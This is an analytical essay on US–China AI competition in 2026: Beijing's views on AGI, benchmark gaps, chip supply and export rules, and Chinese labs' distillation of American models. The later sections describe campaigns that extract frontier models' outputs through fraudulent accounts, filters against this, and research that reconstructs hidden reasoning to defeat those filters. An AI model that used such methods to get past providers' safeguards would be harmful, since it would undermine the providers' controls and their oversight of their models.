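Chinese leaders think AI is very important. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that it was important for China to achieve superiority in AI, according to the summary introducing CSET's translation *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he compared the technology to the industrial revolution and the early internet. Chen calls it the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint, and Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the BBC that China "very much sees it as a race". None of this implies that losing the race would be ruinous. Germany and the United States became great industrial powers even though Britain had the industrial revolution first.

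Whether Beijing expects AGI soon is harder to establish. In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. A month later the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argued that the Party-state regarded general intelligence as both attainable and necessary. Its evidence included state-built computing centres and a claim by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty. But the chief executive's claim shows what one company believes, and the computing centres would be useful even to a government that expected only better industrial software. In 2026 another article in The Wire China said it was a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic uses means China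 doesn't take AGI seriously.

China's official documents are open to interpretation. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). Yet in the Tsinghua collection, published three months later, Lu Chuanying says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. The disagreement may come from the plan's wording, which one participant in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* calls ambiguous. The passage takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Lu describes a strategy of spreading AI through the economy without betting everything on a breakthrough at the frontier, and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise finds Chinese officials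 focused on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. A government that thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate all others would probably say more about it, at least in private.

Evidence from 2026 suggests growing concern. In July Xi publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk for AI specifically, but doubts that it shows Chinese leaders share Western worries about superintelligence. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article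 did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. Mint reports that in September, a day after Chen's article appeared, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering".

Chinese statements about the dangers of AI are weak evidence that Beijing fears coming second. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists about extinction, reckless competition and the need for global rules. These could support a safety agreement between two separate programmes just as well as a joint project, and none concedes that China would be ruined if the United States came first. Beijing's polite response to Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", is weaker evidence still. The foreign ministry said that it "attaches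 importance" to his use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but it might have said so out of courtesy.

Chinese companies appear to expect more from AI than their government does. In July Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, according to Mint. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese firms now believe in AGI but are not yet persuaded about superintelligence. If so, they expect machines that match people at most work, but have not concluded that the first to build them will gain a permanent lead. Beijing could adopt the companies' view quickly, since it seems to have changed its position quickly on safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in the DigiChina forum that officials treated the safety of foundation models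 as a distant, low priority while Chinese models lagged, and became more proactive as the models approached the frontier.

Chinese leaders probably put the value of following nearer to 20 than to 5. Chen fears that an American lead would bring exclusion, dependence and foreign interference, which are serious but survivable. But public statements are a poor guide to what leaders believe. As Fearon explains, a government that privately believed second place to be ruinous would have good reason to hide it, since admitting it would invite a worse offer. Spending is harder to fake. A sudden national programme to build AGI, funded with money diverted from the industrial uses Beijing now favours, would be better evidence that its leaders think second place ruinous than another article in *Qiushi*.

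## How far China trails and whether its chips can close the gap

In the worked example, China's answer depended heavily on its chance of reaching parity on its own. Outsiders don't know how Chinese leaders rate that chance, but they can measure how far behind Chinese models are and estimate how many chips China can get.

Analysts usually measure the gap as a lag, the number of months since the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to nine months, and much of the variation comes from which tests analysts use.

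### How evaluators turn test scores into months

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

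Averaging the percentages would mix easy tests with hard ones. CAISI instead uses a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five subjects equally. It rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

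CAISI estimates the gap in months by plotting the ability of each country's best models against their release dates, fitting a straight line for each country, and measuring how far apart in time the lines are. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
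| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-style science problems | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
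| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

The two models are an average of 4 points apart on the last six benchmarks and 35 points apart on the first three. The eight-month estimate therefore depends heavily on three tests, two of which CAISI built. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggests that DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, or that the US government may be reporting that American models do best on tests only it can run.

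The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, made the abstract puzzles, and DeepSeek's model did nearly as badly on them. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score that DeepSeek reported to check that it was running the model properly. Its hacking challenges come from a platform that Arizona State University developed. PortBench is harder to defend because CAISI has not yet published it, so outsiders can't check it.

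Unpublished tests have the advantage that developers can't train on them. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many AI companies choose which training data to buy based on the benchmarks where they trail. American companies do this too, so public scores probably overstate every model's ability, but most of all when a developer has concentrated on a few tests. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it selected, put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. Those scores may all be accurate, but the model can still be eight months behind on tasks DeepSeek left out.

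### Why a gap of 3% can be a gap of several months

Chinese newspapers tend to report the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The estimate comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research firm, and follows DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's annual AI Index, which used data up to March. Stanford's 2.7% in March and Bloomberg's 9% in May must come from different rankings.

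Such percentages are hard to interpret because most ability scales have no natural zero. On the index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released three days earlier in April 2026, scored 151.6. The gap of 6.6 points is about 4% of GPT-5.5's score. But Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals nearly six months of progress. If Epoch AI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 0.6% but still equal nearly six months of progress.

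Scores measured as a percentage of correct answers have a different problem, which is that they can't go above 100%. Two models that score 97% and 100% on a mathematics test may differ a lot on harder problems.

Even on a single scale, converting points into months is rough. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The gap between open and closed models also isn't quite the gap between the two countries, because some of the strongest Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American.

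Estimates differ widely on how far Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, trails the best American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten them in tests of building web pages, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reported that its developer called it comparable to them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The Epoch AI estimate used a provisional score that the blogger calculated from early results. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to short coding jobs and tasks the model carries out as an agent, both of which K3 is good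 at, while Epoch AI adjusts for the difficulty of each test.

All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. A government deciding whether to join would also want to know how long it will take to match the current American models, which can be longer. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the models that K3 had caught up with. scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos on Epoch AI's index in March 2027, about 11 months after Mythos's release, with a plausible range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Z.AI's claim to have matched Mythos by August would shorten the wait to four months, but it covers only finding security flaws, not general ability.

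Release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of the lead.

### The trend to December 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three or more years ahead, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average on the index of Epoch AI, and the gap has varied between four months and fourteen. The large narrowing therefore happened early. The later evidence is mixed:

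- In November 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, scored 56% on a software test on which Anthropic's Opus 4, about six months older, scored 67%.
- In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports.
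- In July, Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, after new models from Moonshot and from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper he writes for.
- By September, the software organisation Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could widen to as much as nine months.

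The British cybersecurity figure matters because hacking is one of the abilities governments fear most. It averages 70 tests of specific skills, and the gap is somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. These results are preliminary, and the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Still, K3 was clearly better than the best Chinese model of a month before, which reached only step 11 of the network attack.

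The evidence best fits a lag of four to eight months in general ability, with a shorter lag on popular coding tests and a longer one on extended hacking tasks. The gap hasn't closed steadily since 2023. In December, Qian wrote that Epoch AI's index consistently shows China "nowhere close to catching up".

### Sixteen times the compute

Chinese labs are much closer to the frontier than their chip supply would predict. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and writes about AI risk, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Researchers it cites estimate that on computing power alone China should be about 13 months behind, twice the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports from dozens of tests. Distillation, which the next section examines, probably accounts for much of the difference. 80,000 Hours wants to persuade readers that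 the United States has room to slow down, and a low estimate of Chinese computing power helps its case.

It also estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much new AI computing power as China, presumably counting the chips American companies design and have made in Taiwan. This ratio is larger than the ratio of total compute because much of China's compute comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. If Chinese chips supply only a third of a stock one-sixteenth the size of America's, they amount to about one forty-eighth of the American stock, which roughly agrees with the production figure.

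China's other advantages do little to make up for this. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. But Qian argues that the binding limit is the supply of advanced chips and memory, which cheap power can't replace. The shortage also makes recruitment harder, because researchers have less freedom to try out ideas when compute is scarce. Chinese labs also pay about an eighth of what American labs pay. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

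### Making an AI chip in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, but Nvidia has a long lead in the software developers need to run their models well on a chip. Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each. This is inconvenient, but a large lab can overcome it. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Ahmed.

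A factory then uses light to print the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest patterns, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories can print fairly fine patterns on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

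China also can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip. The chip needs it because it spends much of its time moving data. American rules have banned the sale of this memory to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, and that the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. If the stockpiles ran out and smuggling stopped, Huawei would have to make far fewer chips or slower ones until Chinese memory makers could expand.

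The number of working chips a factory makes depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function. If a wafer has room for 60 AI chips, the factory gets 48 working chips at a yield of 80% and 18 at 30%. Yields are lowest for large chips, because one defect can ruin the whole chip. Manufacturers rarely publish their yields, so outside estimates of Huawei's output can easily be wrong by a large factor. Yield is also where China could improve fastest, since factories usually raise it with practice, without new machines. For example, raising yield from 30% to 60% would double a factory's output.

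If China halved the fiftyfold ratio every year, it would match American production in five to six years, but the United States would still have the larger stock of chips for some time after that.

### American chips by other routes

For now, Chinese labs rely on Nvidia chips. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200 to China, but the Chinese government told AI companies to wait because it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia sells these cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under US export limits.

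Smugglers also supply some chips. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, and in one case smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement seems to reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

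The largest source is rented compute abroad, which export rules long did not cover because the chips never entered China. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

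On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. A typical server holds eight, so the engineers in Malaysia would have used more than three times the limit.

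The rule's drafters tried to close the obvious gaps. Data centres that share their work count as one. The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by an American law firm. It can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

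But the rule isn't a complete ban. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the government could approve some rentals, perhaps as part of a wider bargain. The rule exempts customers who stay below the limit, as well as the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. To enforce it, officials will also have to find out who the customers are. The department issued the rule after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Those reports are a reason to wait for evidence of enforcement.

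The effect on Chinese labs is not yet clear. According to Ahmed, by late November Z.AI had reportedly delayed releases, and data centres in Asia had spare capacity to rent. The rule can explain only part of this, because it was due to take effect on 19 November and data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days from then to obtain licences. Many could therefore have carried on until mid-February 2027. Ahmed also blames the immaturity of Chinese chips and an American campaign against distillation. Chinese labs may have slowed because they expected to lose capacity, or because moving a model to Huawei's chips takes time.

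### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, argued that export controls cost his company the Chinese market, and that selling more chips to China would keep its developers on American technology. The reasoning is plausible. A Chinese lab that can't get Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei. Its money pays for better designs and its engineers fix Huawei's software, which makes the move easier for the next lab. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's Ascend chips is the kind of change Huang warned about. His argument may be right, but he had billions of dollars in sales at stake, so it's worth looking for support from other sources.

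The best reply to this argument is that when the controls loosened, Beijing told its companies to wait instead of letting them buy H200s freely. The Chinese government wants its own chip industry whether or not Washington sells, so renewed sales would probably not have stopped it from building one. Huawei also doesn't lack customers as long as Chinese labs are desperate for compute. It can't make enough chips because it is short of lithography machines and memory, and extra demand wouldn't fix either shortage.

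The controls have probably sped up the parts of the industry that improve with money and practice, such as design, software and perhaps yield. They have held back the parts that depend on foreign machines and memory, and those parts currently limit Chinese output. That could change if a Chinese company learned to build an advanced lithography machine. Tang Jie, a Z.AI co-founder and Tsinghua University professor, still lists high-end computing chips among the areas where China has to catch up, according to China Daily.

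### What each forecast implies for joining

The forecasts disagree about whether China will catch up. scaling01 finds that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 if recent trends on the Artificial Analysis index continue. The trend lines on Epoch AI's index never cross. Ahmed's nine-month gap would widen. The table below applies the worked example to each forecast, with invented probabilities and values. As before, parity is worth 50, and joining is worth 35 if the United States keeps its promises and 5 if it doesn't.

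| Forecast | Chance of parity | Value of following | Outside option | Confidence China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China catches up around the end of 2027 | 50% | 20 | 35 | 100% |
| The lag stays at about six months, and followers get most of the benefit | 10% | 30 | 32 | 90% |
| The lag stays at about six months, and followers do moderately well | 10% | 20 | 23 | 60% |
| The lag widens as compute runs short | 5% | 10 | 12 | 23% |

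If China expects a steady lag, its decision on junior status depends more on how much six months matter than on the lag itself. Of the four cases, only a widening gap makes junior membership attractive to a China that distrusts the United States.

Having fewer chips could make following the American frontier less valuable to China than the lag in ability suggests. With a sixteenth of the chips, China could match an American model and still run far fewer copies of it. If the main use of AI becomes running millions of copies as workers or researchers, a China six months behind in ability could be much further behind in what it gets done.

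By the summer of 2027, Chinese labs will have released models trained after the transition period for rented data centres ends, and their scores will show how much the labs had depended on foreign compute. If the Chinese government received an offer before then, it would have good reason to delay its answer, though it would risk a worse offer if the gap widened.

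## Distillation and open-weight models as ways to keep up

Chinese labs have perhaps a sixteenth of the compute of American labs but trail them by only months, partly because they learn from American models. As long as they can do this, China gets much of what a joint project would offer without joining one.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

Once a language model has learned to imitate text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This takes a lot of computing power because many attempts fail. American firms now use more than half of their computing power on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

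Distillation lets a Chinese lab skip much of the trial and error that an American lab has already paid for. The Chinese lab sends questions to the stronger American model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters found many cases of distillation in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

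The student does not receive the teacher's weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the student learns to answer as the teacher would on the kinds of question the lab asked, and that how well it learns depends partly on how many answers the lab can collect and how much compute it has for training. So a lab still needs chips, and it also needs a fairly large student. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test. After distillation, a student nearly as large scored 72.6%, but the smallest, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, scored 28.9%.

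Those scores come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The gains are also uneven. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation can give a lab a large boost in an area where it has no training set-up of its own, but most distillation is routine work in which a strong model helps clean up existing data.

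### What else a follower gains

A follower would have advantages even if it could not query American models. It would know what works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Researchers can also reconstruct methods from published work. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Other methods spread through gossip, spies and staff who change employers.

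Training materials also get cheaper. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and for simulated tasks that models can practise on. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, sellers often offer the same materials more widely some months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk compares all these gains to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind.

But American labs can also read DeepSeek's papers and analyze its open-weight models, and Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps labs with little compute much more than it helps rivals with more compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

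### What following is worth in months

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow. The first figure is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag. The second adds the time China gains by following, for which the article relies on the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose estimates 80,000 Hours also uses.

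Judging by how ability has risen with compute in the past, the institute estimates that American labs' sixteenfold advantage in compute should give them a 13-month lead. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments distilling R1 into smaller models, that distillation cuts this lead by half, or about 6.5 months.

Sixteen is four doublings, so the calculation makes each doubling of compute worth a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to having four times as many chips, which is 80,000 Hours' comparison and fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. But "several-fold" covers a wide range. If China is seven months behind with distillation, it would be about 10 months behind without it if distillation saved only a factor of two in compute, and about 17 months behind if it saved a factor of eight.

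The evidence leaves a wide range for how much compute distillation saves. When Epoch AI examined the effect of distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, it found a several-fold saving on a science test but a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. Neither result shows how much compute a lab saves when it wants a model that is good at everything.

Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to distillation from the 13 that compute predicts gives almost exactly the lag that Epoch AI observes. This fit is suspiciously close, because it leaves nothing for proven methods, cheap data or stolen secrets, which ChinaTalk's author thinks are also worth something. The author also adds about two months to the true American lead, because American labs often keep their best models internal for a while. But if the lag is really nine months and compute predicts 13, all forms of following together are worth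 only four months. They could be worth more only if Chinese labs on their own would do worse than their compute predicts, or if the 13-month figure is too low.

Hindustan Times reports a lower estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. He thinks the gap is three to six months and could almost double without distillation, to a year at most.

ChinaTalk's article argues that the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead. This argument is stronger the more China depends on American models, so the author had a reason to prefer a high estimate of that dependence. I would put the value of following at three to ten months, and distillation is probably the largest part of it.

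### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese labs had exchanged over 16 million messages with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mostly by way of resellers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

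The accusations grew in June, when Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. In September, according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed an Alibaba campaign of 151 million messages aimed at software engineering and long tasks. The same month, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of widely distilling its models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

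Anthropic's evidence that the labs collected its models' answers looks fairly strong. Anthropic matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and to particular DeepSeek researchers, and it matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to the company's published product plans. But outsiders can't check the underlying records, and message counts don't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek made the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by the spring, yet it accounted for under 1% of the messages Anthropic reported in February. DeepSeek may have collected more answers from OpenAI's models or through accounts nobody traced, but it may also have needed fewer.

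Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. It supports export controls and argues that distillation explains why Chinese labs do well despite them.

Chinese companies have mostly not answered the specific charges. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu 2026) reports that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times's request for comment when the paper reported Anthropic's accusation in June. Ahmed reports that several Chinese labs deny relying on distillation, which is a narrower claim than denying that they use it.

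Other Chinese commentators argue that everybody distils. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the technique is standard, since American labs use it to make cheap versions of their own models, but the dispute is about collecting a competitor's outputs in violation of its terms of service. When American officials raised this in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation and made no concrete commitments, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, The Straits Times reports.

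A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Whether American companies can stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

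Cutting the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a lab can obtain by 90% may still leave it enough for distillation. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were sufficient to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion, which is probably too little. The comparison is rough, because R1's answers included its full reasoning and Claude's now don't.

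Distillers can also work around the defences. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved a great deal. Hiding the reasoning matters less in programming, because the customer has to see the code and the commands the model issues. A Chinese lab can test which code works, train on that, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have followed most closely in programming. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

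If the gap widened in 2027, it would be hard to tell how much was due to this crackdown and how much to the November rule on rented chips.

### Close behind without a route to first place

A follower that depends on the leader's models can stay close for years without getting any nearer to overtaking. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but goes nowhere without it. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his AI staff not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the frontier that way. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Another report, mentioned in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and he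 may have had both motives.

Zhang's ban is better evidence than most statements on this subject because it required a sacrifice. ByteDance could accept that because it earns money from other products, but a start-up that must release a competitive model every few months could not easily do the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in 2024, when he said that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality.

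Distillation does not strictly limit how capable the student model can become. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as an example of a Chinese model being more than an inferior copy. A lab can distil to catch up and then use its own reinforcement learning to go further, and Epoch AI observes that catching up makes it easier to jump ahead later. But that reinforcement learning takes compute, which Chinese labs lack. Researchers at some of these labs also suspect that AI that builds its own successors may need infrastructure that labs relying on distillation won't have.

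In the worked example, China's ability to follow is little evidence about its chance of parity, but it makes second place more valuable, which is enough to make joining less attractive. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member could buy access to the models the project chose to offer. A Chinese lab that uses resellers already gets similar access. That access is less reliable and breaks the seller's terms, but China doesn't have to close its frontier programme or accept a lower rank to get it.

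However, Chinese labs can only copy models that somebody sells. American companies sell theirs widely because they need the revenue and would lose customers to competitors if they held back. A joint project with no close rival would be under less pressure to sell. It could keep its strongest models for its own research, or offer them only to members whose customers it could identify.

By ChinaTalk's reasoning about delayed releases, if American labs held each model back for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Anthropic may already be giving up about 5% to 7% of its revenue to make distillation harder, according to Hindustan Times, and a government-funded project could afford to give up more. Chinese leaders who expect to keep following cheaply would value membership more if they concluded that the project would prevent this.

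The same dependence gives Washington less reason to offer China votes in exchange for its cooperation. A ChinaTalk article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own labs without an agreement with China, because Chinese labs would slow down too. One of the main arguments for bringing China into a joint project is that it would otherwise race ahead while the members were being careful, but that threat would be weaker if China could only follow.

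### Open weights as a strategy

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American labs keep theirs closed. Publishing makes particular sense for a company short of chips, because customers who download the weights can run the model on their own hardware instead of the company's. Publishing also draws in users who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China.

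The models have spread quickly. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and it reached OpenRouter's top three within the month. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's figures are misleading because most Claude users, for example, don't go through it.

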